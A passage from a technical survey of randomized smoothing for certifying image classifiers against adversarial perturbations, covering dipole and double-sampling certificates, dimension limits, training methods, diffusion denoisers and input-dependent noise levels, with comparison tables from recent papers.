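Suppose that p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. The certified radius is 0.82 if wrong labels always come in mirrored pairs, the same as when the slope is zero. It is 0.65 if the labels of the two copies in a pair are independent, and the standard 0.64 if wrong labels never come in pairs. The method therefore helps much only if errors in opposite directions tend to occur together.

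The estimates of S and N don't get worse with dimension, but each pair of noisy copies counts as a single draw, which increases the sampling error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with σ = 0.25, dipole smoothing modestly increased the certified radius, mainly with a million copies per image and mostly for images with small radii. Where the radius was already large, the extra sampling error sometimes reduced it, typically by less than 1%.

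### A limit on the slope of the base model

The half-space requires f to jump from one class to the other. A continuous score whose slope never exceeds L can't jump, so knowing L should also enlarge the radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre et al., 2025) combines smoothing with such a Lipschitz bound.

The worst case for two classes follows from the earlier argument. It is a ramp, a score that falls from 1 to 0 along the direction of attack at slope L, the steepest allowed. Any other score with the same average at x and the same slope limit starts at or below the ramp and ends at or above it in that direction. It can cross the ramp only once, from below to above, because it can't fall faster than the ramp does. The ramp therefore has more of its weight where a shift along the attack reduces the average most, so its average falls at least as far as that of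 any other score.

By symmetry, the average reaches one half when the input reaches the middle of the ramp. The certified radius D is therefore the distance at which a ramp would produce the observed average p:

p = P(Z + U ≤ D),

where Z is normal noise of level σ and U is uniform over an interval of width 1/L centred on 0. The result is roughly Φ⁻¹(p)·√(σ² + 1/(12L²)). For an average score of 0.9 with σ = 0.5 and L = 1, the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.74. This recovers some of the robustness that the standard formula fails to detect in gradual scores.

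This is a certificate only if someone has proved the value of L. Delattre and colleagues only estimate the slopes of deep networks in their experiments, and an estimate can miss a steep but narrow step. Levine and colleagues give an example in which the slope is 2N with probability 1/(2N) and 0 otherwise. The average slope is 1, but more than half the time all N samples have a slope of 0. They add that computing the exact constant is NP-hard for unrestricted networks and that proven upper bounds are typically very large.

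Even if the estimates of L were proven upper limits, they would hardly change the radius. The estimate of 3.8 for the network trained at σ = 1.0 would increase it by 0.3%, and the estimate of 19 at σ = 0.5 would increase it by 0.05%. To increase the radius by 10% at σ = 0.5, L must be at most about 1.26. Some networks are designed to have a small proven L, but Levine and colleagues object that using them would defeat the purpose of randomized smoothing, which is to certify any classifier.

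### Safe regions that aren't balls

The gradient's direction doesn't help against ℓ2 attacks, since the worst attack goes directly against the gradient, but it shows where the input is safer. Mohapatra and colleagues use it to certify a whole region around x. They prove that this region is convex and symmetric around the line of the gradient. It extends farthest in the direction that increases A's share and least far in the opposite direction.

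For a flat boundary, the certified region is the entire half-space on A's side. Only a half-space has the largest possible slope for its p_A, so these two pieces of information identify f completely. The ℓ2 radius stays the same because the boundary is no farther away, but the certified region grows from a ball to a half-space, so its volume becomes infinite.

The additional volume matters when perturbations are measured in other ways. A perturbation's ℓ1 length is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, and its ℓ∞ length is the largest of these changes. The table compares the certified ball with the certified half-space for a CIFAR-10 image at distance 0.64 from a flat boundary. The normal is the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

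| Certified region | ℓ1 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.64 | 0.012 |
| Half-space, normal equal in all coordinates | 35 | 0.012 |
| Half-space, normal in a random direction | about 10 | 0.014 |
| Half-space, normal along one coordinate | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The certified radius is also larger against an attacker who may change only the red channel. If the normal is spread evenly over the three colours, the ℓ2 radius is 1.11 instead of 0.64.

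In experiments with the networks of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy rose substantially for ℓ1 and red-channel attacks, mostly at small radii, but only marginally for general ℓ2 attacks. Mohapatra and colleagues show these gains in plots without percentages. Uniform noise still gave better results for ℓ1 attacks, but it does poorly against ℓ2 attacks.

Sampling error limits how much the method can enlarge the ℓ∞ radius. The ℓ1 radius requires the largest absolute entry of the gradient, while the ℓ∞ radius requires the sum of the absolute values of all entries. With 200,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, Mohapatra and colleagues' bounds allow an error of 0.01 in σ times the largest entry, but 6.3 in σ times the sum. For a 90% majority, σ times the sum can't exceed 9.7. They obtained a small ℓ∞ improvement with 4 million copies per image, and otherwise kept the radius that follows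 from the ℓ2 ball.

### What the votes alone can't prove in high dimensions

If every coordinate changes by t, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ length of t and an ℓ2 length of t√d. An ℓ2 radius r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

r/√d.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026, or two thirds of a brightness step on the 255-step scale. For Gaussian noise, no proof that uses only p_A can improve this conversion, because the worst-case flat boundary may be perpendicular to the direction in which all coordinates change equally. Certifying changes of up to eight steps would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. When p_A is 99%, that radius requires σ = 5.2, more than five times the difference between black and white.

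Using a different noise distribution doesn't remove the problem. Yang and colleagues, Blum and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues all proved limits of this kind in 2020. The limits concern ℓp lengths with large p, where the ℓp length is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|^p and ℓ∞ is its limit as p grows. According to Mohapatra and colleagues' summary, certified radii in these lengths can't exceed the order of d^(1/p − 1/2) while the classifier keeps high ordinary accuracy. For ℓ∞, this bound is of order 1/√d.

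The ℓ∞ rate has a short explanation. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, with any shape and any correlations, and f depends only on the average of the coordinates after each is multiplied by a fixed sign, plus or minus. An attacker who changes every coordinate by t, with matching signs, moves this signed average by t. The noise variance of the signed average is σ²/d when averaged over all sign patterns, so at least one pattern has a variance no higher than that. For that pattern, a move of t = 6σ/√d is at least six standard deviations. If f puts its threshold halfway, then by Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, A gets at least 90% of the votes before the move and at most 10% afterwards.

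A 90% majority alone therefore can't certify an ℓ∞ radius of 6σ/√d (0.015σ on an ImageNet image) with any noise of standard deviation σ. Gaussian noise certifies 1.28σ/√d, so the best possible noise with the same standard deviation would increase the radius by a factor of less than five.

Mohapatra and colleagues point out that such limits don't cover certificates that use more than the votes at one noise distribution. Because the smoothed share equals its Taylor series, knowing every derivative at x would determine the exact region in which A keeps its majority. Larger radii are therefore possible in principle, but estimating even the first derivative takes so much computation that this approach is unlikely to be practical.

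### Votes under a second kind of noise

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) samples the votes of f under two noise distributions at the same input. The smoothed classifier g uses only one of these distributions. The votes under the other give extra information about f, and the certificate assumes the worst classifier consistent with both sets of votes.

The second distribution can be a truncated version of the first that keeps only noise vectors shorter than some length T, which is close to σ√d in high dimensions. The noisy copies it produces all lie in a ball of radius T around the image. Suppose f returns A on all of them. A flat boundary 0.64 from the image would cut through this ball and mislabel many of the copies inside it, so the second set of votes rules it out. All the votes against A must then come from outside the ball.

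Li and colleagues call this property concentration: f makes no errors, except on a set of probability zero, within a ball that contains a fixed share of the Gaussian noise. If it holds and d is sufficiently large, they prove a certified ℓ2 radius of at least

0.02σ√d.

The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ in any dimension, which avoids the limits above. Since pixel values are bounded, no certified ℓ2 radius could grow faster than √d, so the paper describes this rate as optimal.

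The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary Gaussian noise, whose vectors all have nearly the same length. Suppose that f returns A only inside the ball that contains 90% of the noise. A shift of r raises the typical squared distance from the ball's centre by r². At σ = 0.5, a shift of 5.0 pushes half of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image out of the ball, and a shift of 13 does the same for an ImageNet image. The shift needed to push out half of the copies grows only as the fourth root of the dimension d.

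The method therefore uses generalized Gaussian noise, with a density proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k)·exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)),

where σ′ keeps the average squared length at σ²d. Its direction is still uniform, but its length varies much more. On CIFAR-10, the squared length of Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 2.6% of its mean, compared with 41% for the setting that Li and colleagues chose, k = d/2 − 6. A shift then has to be comparable to the whole length of the noise, σ√d, before it pushes many more copies out of the ball.

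Exact concentration is unrealistic for a network with adversarial examples, because if the points in a small neighbourhood of such an example also get the wrong label, noise lands there with a positive probability, however tiny. Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against noise length for 100 ImageNet images and found that a significant share may satisfy the concentration property, but sampling can't confirm this. If all of 50,000 noisy copies get label A, this proves only that at least 99.985% of such copies would. In the paper's simulations, allowing for this uncertainty quickly suppresses the √d growth of the radius, although the radius remains larger than the standard one.

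The measured gains are therefore much smaller than the theorem suggests. Li and colleagues trained networks on images with generalized Gaussian noise and compared both certificates on 1,000 test images, with 100,000 noisy copies in total for each. Double sampling splits these copies and the failure probability equally between the two distributions. The table gives certified accuracy with the standard certificate, then with double sampling, using the best of three noise levels.

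| Radius | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.9%, 97.0% | 41.3%, 42.7% | 47.0%, 48.4% |
| 1.0 | 88.4%, 89.8% | 18.9%, 20.6% | 33.2%, 35.3% |
| 2.0 | 25.5%, 34.1% | 4.1%, 6.4% | 13.7%, 18.7% |

The extra calculation takes 3 to 11 seconds per image, compared with roughly 200 seconds for sampling on ImageNet. But the comparison holds the noise fixed, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, with strong training and the standard certificate, gives similar or slightly higher certified accuracy. They suggest that training methods designed for double sampling could change this, since existing ones favour the standard certificate. In one test, on a network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise but smoothed with generalized Gaussian noise, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius.

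### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

Cohen and colleagues responded to the dimension problem by arguing that larger images tolerate more noise. If σ can grow in proportion to an image's width, the ℓ2 radius can too, and the ℓ∞ radius stays constant.

Li and colleagues provide a test by comparing ImageNet with Tiny-ImageNet, which contains shrunken ImageNet pictures. ImageNet images are typically 224 pixels wide, 3.5 times the 64 pixels of Tiny-ImageNet. Averaging blocks of pixels could therefore reduce noise of σ = 0.5 to about 0.14, which should make the majorities on ImageNet much larger. But the distributions of p_A at σ = 0.5 were almost the same over 1,000 test images from each dataset. This is evidence against the reply, but it is not conclusive, because ImageNet has five times as many classes and its images are harder to classify.

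In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, the standard certificate gave a certified accuracy of 10.2% at radius 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and at radius 2.25 on ImageNet. ImageNet images are seven times as wide, so the ImageNet radius would have been 10.5 if tolerance grew in proportion to width. The ℓ∞ radius at this accuracy was 0.027 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. Again, the tasks differ in difficulty, and the experiments used no noise level above 1.0, which by itself kept the ImageNet radii well below 10.

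The reply is correct that a system could shrink an ImageNet picture to 32 × 32 pixels first and keep the ℓ∞ radius of a classifier for small pictures, but it would lose the larger picture's extra detail. A network that relies on that detail can't tolerate seven times the noise, which probably explains why certified ℓ2 radii on ImageNet are only moderately larger than on CIFAR-10.

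## How are the noise level and the base classifier chosen, and what accuracy results?

Extra information about a given base classifier f increases the certified radius only slightly, so most progress in certified accuracy has come from better base classifiers. No single noise level σ is best at every radius. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues listed the σ that gave the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet at each radius.

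| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

The third row seems to contain a misprint. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.5 can't certify any radius above 1.91, so the 19% probably belongs to σ = 1.0, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

### What more noise gains and loses

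Certifying a radius r requires the leading class to have a vote share of at least Φ(r/σ). For r = 1, this is 99.997% at σ = 0.25, 97.7% at σ = 0.5 and 84.1% at σ = 1. A sample of 100,000 noisy copies can't establish a share of 99.997%, even if the vote is unanimous.

However, the majority shrinks as σ grows, as in the earlier examples, and this at least cancels the gain near a flat or outward-bulging boundary. In those cases, more noise helps a fixed base classifier only by raising the sampling limit of 3.81σ.

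Suppose two CIFAR-10 images lie at distances of 2.0 and 0.3 inside a boundary with the curvature of the earlier example, K = 3.07, and the boundary keeps its shape farther out. Smoothing moves the boundary inward by 1.54σ². The certified radius of the image at distance 2.0 can't exceed either of the two limits in the table.

| σ | Far image: sampling limit | Far image: distance to smoothed boundary | Near image: distance to smoothed boundary |
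|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 1.62 | none, wrong class |
| 1 | 3.81 | 0.46 | none, wrong class |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the far image's radius from 0.95 to about 1.6, but the near image is no longer classified correctly. Raising σ to 1 makes the results worse for both images. The best σ for the far image is about 0.45, where the two limits are equal.

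Real classifiers can show the same pattern. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* tested one classifier at several noise levels with 10,000 copies per image, which limits the certified radius to 3.20σ, or 1.60 at σ = 0.5. At every listed radius below 1.60, certified accuracy was higher at σ = 0.5 than at σ = 1.0. At radius 1.5, it was 34.8% at σ = 0.5 and 29.4% at σ = 1.0 on ImageNet, and 11.2% and 10.3% on CIFAR-10. σ = 1.0 did better only beyond 1.60, where no image can be certified at σ = 0.5.

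### Training a network to vote well under noise

Cohen and colleagues trained their networks by Gaussian augmentation, the training on noisy images described earlier. It lowers the usual loss on single noisy copies, −log f_y(x + ε), where f_y is the network's score for the correct class y. This also helps the average over noise because

−log E[f_y(x + ε)] ≤ E[−log f_y(x + ε)].

The left side is the loss of the averaged score, and the right side is the loss that training minimises. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* uses this inequality to explain why training on random noisy copies improves the smoothed classifier. The two sides can differ a lot. If the correct class scores 0.9 on half of the copies and 0.1 on the rest, the left side is 0.69 and the right side is 1.20. Several later methods therefore optimise the averaged score more directly.

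Salman and colleagues combined noise with adversarial training in a method they called SmoothAdv. Its objective is the loss of the averaged score at the worst input within a distance r:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of −log E[f_y(x + δ + ε)].

The method estimates the average from a few noisy copies, follows its gradient to find a harmful δ, and trains the network on noisy copies of x + δ. These copies overlap with those of x but lie more towards the nearest part of the decision boundary, so training concentrates there, which should also raise the vote share at x.

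MACER, which Zhai and colleagues published in 2020, maximises the certified radius itself. A vote count gives training no direction, because a tiny change to the network's weights usually changes no vote. MACER therefore uses the average scores f̄, which do change, and minimises an objective of the form

−log f̄_y(x) + λ·max(0, γ − R(x)).

R(x) is the radius formula applied to the average scores, and λ sets the weight of the second term, which applies only to images that the averaged scores classify correctly. The cap γ stops the method from trying to enlarge radii that are already large. Without it, images whose top average score is near 1 would dominate training, because Φ⁻¹ is so steep there. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is 5.7 at 0.9 and 297 at 0.999.

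Consistency training, by Jeong and Shin (2020), adds two terms to the ordinary loss on noisy copies:

λE[KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x + ε))] + ηH(f̄(x)).

The first term penalises copies whose scores differ from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term penalises the entropy of the average, which is large when the scores are spread over many classes. This discourages the network from becoming consistent by giving every class a similar score. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses this method to train one of its components because it was the fastest of the competitive methods.

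Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, derive a penalty on the network's weights for a classifier that takes a vote over random changes to both the input and the weights. They prove a bound on the vote's error on new data that holds within a certified radius. Both the bound and the radius depend on the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch its input. This norm tends to be large when the weight vectors of different units point in similar directions. For independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, the correlation between two units' outputs before activation equals the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The method therefore penalises correlations between outputs, which take little compute to measure.

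The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, for the main training methods and for the diffusion denoiser described in the next part. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) compiled these results in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*.

| Method | CIFAR-10: radius 0, 0.5, 1.0 | ImageNet: radius 0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation (2019) | 83, 43, 22 | 67, 49, 37, 19 |
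| SmoothAdv (2019) | 82, 54, 32 | 67, 56, 43, 27 |
| MACER (2020) | 81, 59, 38 | 68, 57, 43, 25 |
| Consistency (2020) | 78, 58, 38 | 55, 50, 44, 24 |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 80, 55, 37 | 76, 61, 41, 21 |

Better training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 from 22% to 38% within a year, with only a small loss at radius 0. A single row of the table can combine results from several classifiers with different noise levels. For example, the 67% in the ImageNet row for Gaussian augmentation comes from σ = 0.25, which can't certify any radius above 0.95. Papers also report different figures for the same method. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* lists SmoothAdv at 63.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, more than 9 percentage points above the figure in the table.

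### Removing the noise first

In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, in which a denoiser cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary network classifies it. The certificate stays valid because the denoiser and the network together form the base classifier.

The denoiser D was trained with two objectives: the mean squared difference between D(x + ε) and the clean image x, and a stability loss that penalised disagreement between the classifier's predictions on D(x + ε) and on x. Stability loss worked better because it preserves the details that the classifier uses. The method has the advantage of not requiring the classifier to be retrained, but it certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Gaussian augmentation.

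Carlini and colleagues made this approach competitive in 2022 by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to predict the noise ε in an image of the form

x_t = √α·x + √(1 − α)·ε,

where ε has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate and α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. Dividing x_t by √α leaves the clean image plus noise of variance

σ² = (1 − α)/α.

Each step of the diffusion model therefore corresponds to one smoothing noise level. The procedure in *Beyond Classification* (2025) adds noise of level σ to the image, multiplies the result by √α for the matching step, denoises it with the diffusion model, and passes the denoised image to the classifier. For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, α = 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.894.

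Carlini and colleagues denoise in a single step. The result is the model's estimate of the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it tends to be blurred where the noise has hidden detail. Several smaller steps can produce sharper images, but they take longer and accumulate errors. Lei and colleagues measured time and certified accuracy on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies per image. Single-step denoising took almost 4 minutes per image and reached 41.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. DensePure, which uses more denoising steps, took 17 minutes and reached 38.0%. Voting over five denoised versions of each copy increased the time to 52 minutes and the accuracy to 38.4%. At radius 0.5, the vote reached 64.6%, compared with 61.0% for single-step denoising.

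*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also uses 20 denoising steps but guides them with the input, within a differential privacy budget. It reports better results than the single-step method at σ = 1.5 and 2.0.

Denoising errors grow with the noise. If the model estimates the noise as ε̂ instead of ε, the denoised image is

x + σ(ε − ε̂),

so σ multiplies any error in the estimate. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* measured the distance between clean and denoised versions of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it rose steadily with σ. A classifier that has learned only from clean images can fail on the altered ones. This is the covariate shift of the title, a difference between the inputs in training and those in use.

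In that paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 23.0% to 42.8%. The paper's own method draws random noise ε, changes it slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and trains on the result. This raised certified accuracy to 46.6%.

Fine-tuning probably also explains why papers disagree about diffusion denoisers at large radii. Lei and colleagues write that diffusion denoisers perform poorly there. Their ImageNet baseline, which used a standard classifier, reached 21% certified accuracy at radius 2.0, compared with 27% for SmoothAdv. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* describes large radii as a strength of diffusion denoisers and reports 39% at the same radius with a fine-tuned classifier.

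Lei and colleagues combine the denoiser and classifier in one network, which they train in two stages. The first stage uses no labels. Each training pair consists of the same clean image with the same noise vector added at two slightly different levels, and the network learns to represent both similarly while keeping different images apart. A chain of such pairs connects every noisy image to its clean original. The second stage trains the network on labels at one noise level, using consistency training. They report that one of their networks failed to train well with the second stage alone. Classifying a noisy copy takes one pass through the network, and certifying an ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies took 6 seconds instead of almost 4 minutes.

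### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The table shows, in percent, some of the highest certified accuracies for ℓ2 perturbations reported in this period. "Harmful noise" is the method of *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, and "single network" is the method of Lei and colleagues. The last two rows come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. A dash means the paper's main comparison doesn't include that radius.

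| Method | Base model | σ | Copies | Ordinary accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | | |
| Harmful noise | diffusion denoiser, 110-layer residual network | probably 0.5 | 10,000 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 46.6 | – | – |
| Single network | vision transformer | best of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 100,000 | 83.6 | 61.4 | 39.2 | – | – |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | | | |
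| Harmful noise | diffusion denoiser, 87-million-parameter transformer | 0.5, but 1.0 at radius 2.0 | 10,000 | 79, but 68 at radius 2.0 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |
| Single network | deeper vision transformer | best of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 100,000 | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Fixed σ | diffusion denoiser, 305-million-parameter transformer | 0.5 | 10,000 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ chosen for each input | same, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 10,000 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

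At radius 2.5 on ImageNet, harmful noise reached 38% certified accuracy and the single network reached 25.0%. At radius 3.0, harmful noise reached 29%, compared with 12% for the best classifier from Cohen and colleagues (2019).

The harmful-noise method's lead on ImageNet is less certain than it looks because its accuracy was measured on only 100 test images. An accuracy of 64% on that sample has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the 500 images Lei and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10, both papers used 500 images. The 1.4-point difference at radius 0.5 could easily be due to chance, but the 7.4-point difference at radius 1.0 probably isn't.

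Differences between setups matter at least as much. All three papers tested single-step diffusion denoising with a classifier they did not fine-tune, but they used different classifiers and test images. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, the method's certified accuracy was 28.0% for Lei and colleagues, 34.8% in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* and 40% in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. This 12-point spread for nominally the same method is as large as many claimed improvements, so each paper's gain over its own baseline is better evidence than a comparison across rows. At this radius, certified accuracy was 7 points higher with harmful noise than with ordinary fine-tuning.

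The number of noisy copies matters less, except near the sampling limit. Lei and colleagues tested their standard ImageNet network with 10,000 and 100,000 copies, and the larger number raised accuracy by at most 1 percentage point at any radius. Each row of their results combines three noise levels, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row.

Two papers from 2026 report higher numbers that don't belong in this table. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds random components inside the network and limits how steeply its outputs can change. It reports 22.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.25. That radius is 6σ, and certifying it with the standard procedure would take about seven billion noisy samples per image, all classified the same way, so the figure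 can't come from ordinary sampling. It may come from a separate certificate that the paper proves, which divides the gap between the two highest average logits by four.

Lin and colleagues report 84.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3.0, but they measure the radius in ℓ1. A perturbation's ℓ1 length is never smaller than its ℓ2 length, so an ℓ1 guarantee covers fewer perturbations than an ℓ2 guarantee of the same radius. The figures come from their Laplace-bridged approximation instead of from votes on noisy images.

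### Why σ can't simply differ from input to input

In the earlier example with two images, σ = 0.25 suited the near image and about 0.45 the far one. Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing Using Quasiconcave Optimization*, found that as σ increased, the certified radius rose to a single peak and then fell for 97% to 98% of CIFAR-10 images and 90% to 93% of ImageNet images. A short search can therefore find the best σ for an image. It tests whether the radius is rising or falling at the middle of the current range and discards the half without the peak. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.5, this search raised the average radius from 0.54 to 0.66.

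Such a radius is a valid certificate only if every input within it gets the same σ, because the theorem compares votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. If the system selects a different σ at x + δ, it uses a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate at x does not cover.

In the one-dimensional example from the start, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 returns A at the input 0 with a certified radius of 0.85, but with σ = 2 it returns B everywhere. If the system uses σ = 0.5 at 0 but σ = 2 at 0.1, its answer changes from A to B within the certified radius.

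Súkeník and colleagues concluded that several published methods had made this mistake and that their results were therefore untrustworthy. Alfarra and colleagues, who had published one of these methods, acknowledged the problem and changed their method to store each certified ball and reuse its σ for later inputs inside it. Wang and colleagues had used a similar strategy. The answers of a system with such a memory can depend on which inputs it processed earlier, and the system can't process inputs in parallel.

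A certificate could instead allow σ to change gradually between inputs, and Súkeník and colleagues worked out how slowly it must change. Let σ₀ be the noise level at the input and σ₁ that at the altered input. When the two are equal, the squared terms in the ratio of the two Gaussian densities cancel, so the worst-case boundary is flat. When they differ, the squared terms remain and the boundary is a sphere. The worst-case classifier then returns the wrong class inside a ball centred beyond the altered input if σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, and outside a ball if σ₁ is larger.

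In high dimensions, a small change in σ can change such a classifier's prediction even if the input stays the same. Noise vectors on a CIFAR-10 image have a length of about 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 24.9 at σ = 0.45, and each length varies by only about 0.35. If a base classifier returns A for noise longer than 26.3 and B for shorter noise, A gets nearly every vote at σ = 0.5 and almost none at σ = 0.45.

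For σ₁ below σ₀, Súkeník and colleagues prove that no certificate based on p_A alone is possible if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p_A)/d)).

Their slightly sharper version of this limit requires σ₁ to be at least 97.3% of σ₀ on CIFAR-10 and 99.7% on ImageNet for a 90% majority. For a 99.9% majority, the limits are 95.3% and 99.4%. These are the minimums for certifying any radius at all, and a useful radius requires even closer noise levels. The allowed difference shrinks as 1/√d.

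The paper's own method sets σ by the average distance from an image to its 20 nearest training images, and stays within these limits by restricting how fast σ can change. At the slower of the two rates tested, σ changes by at most about 1% per unit of distance. To certify a radius, the method takes the largest and smallest σ that the rate allows at each distance and checks that neither would change the predicted class.

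On CIFAR-10, the method certified more images than a constant σ at 0.12 and 0.25, mostly by softening the sudden drop at the sampling limit. It certified fewer at 0.5. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Numerical problems prevented the method's use on ImageNet.

### A noise level that stays constant nearby

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids these limits by letting σ jump, but only outside the certified ball. Suppose that a rule assigns the same σ to every input within a distance R_σ of x, and that the standard certificate for this σ gives a radius R. Then the system's prediction can't change within

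min(R_σ, R).

Every input within that distance gets the same σ, so the system behaves there like one ordinary smoothed classifier. The result of Súkeník and colleagues doesn't apply, because it concerns pairs of inputs with different noise levels, and the certified ball contains no such pair.

The hard part is proving that the rule chooses the same σ for every input near x. The paper treats the choice of σ as a classification problem, with the labels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and solves it with a second smoothed classifier. This estimator takes a majority vote under noise at a fixed level, and the standard theorem gives the distance R_σ within which its answer can't change. The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and the main classifier's certified radius. For example, if the estimator chooses σ = 0.5 with a radius of 0.9 and the main classifier then certifies 1.2, the final radius is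 0.9. The estimator's noise level must be at least as high as the largest candidate σ, so that R_σ doesn't limit the final radius unnecessarily. Each of the two certificates may fail with probability at most α/2, which keeps the total failure probability at or below α.

To train the estimator, the method finds the certified radius of each training image at each candidate σ, using only 100 noisy copies. It turns these radii into soft labels with the softmax function, so that training penalizes a wrong σ more when it shrinks the radius more. For example, radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give labels of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, which strongly favour the middle level, while radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give labels of 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, since a wrong choice hardly matters there. The method then fine-tunes the main classifier on denoised images at the noise levels that the estimator selects.

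Certifying an image with 10,000 copies took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 seconds for a fixed σ. The main competitor, Multiscale by Jeong and Shin (2024), tries the noise levels one after another and uses the largest that gives a certificate. It took 20.2 seconds on average and up to 42.2 seconds for images that needed all three levels. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

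| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 2.3 |

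The paper emphasises its relative gains over Multiscale of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, each about 6 percentage points. The table only partly supports its further claim that no fixed σ can match its strong performance at both small and large radii. A fixed σ of 0.5 did better than the fine-tuned dual system at every listed radius up to 1.25, even though the fixed-σ classifier was not fine-tuned. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 was also ahead at every radius up to 1.5.

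Unlike σ = 0.5 alone, the dual system can certify some images beyond radius 1.60, the sampling limit for σ = 0.5. Using 100,000 copies would raise this limit to 1.91 but take roughly ten times the computation, so at radius 1.75 the dual system is partly a way to avoid more sampling. With either number of copies, certifying any image beyond 1.91 requires a larger σ.

Part of the dual system's loss at small radii comes from wrong choices of σ, and part from the estimator's own certificate, since the final radius is the smaller of the estimator's and the classifier's radii. The estimator also has to choose σ for every image under heavy noise, even for images it assigns to light noise. The paper's experiments suggest that separate expert classifiers could recover some accuracy. The theorem doesn't require the same network at each σ, so the estimator can send an image to a network trained for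 the chosen level. Combining stronger experts for σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0 in this way gave a better trade-off than combining weaker ones.

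## What happens when the output is a number, a structured prediction or a filtered vote?

So far the base model f has returned one class or scores between 0 and 1. Many models return something else, such as a distance in metres, a label for every pixel or a box around a face. The half-space argument limits how fast the probability of a yes-or-no event can change, so certifying any other output has to start with a suitable yes-or-no question about it.

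### Numbers: the median instead of the mean

Suppose f estimates the distance to the car ahead. The mean of its outputs over noise has a guarantee only if every output lies between known limits l and u. Rescaling the outputs to the range from 0 to 1 then makes the proof for scores apply. If the mean is g at x, a shift of length r keeps it between the two values of

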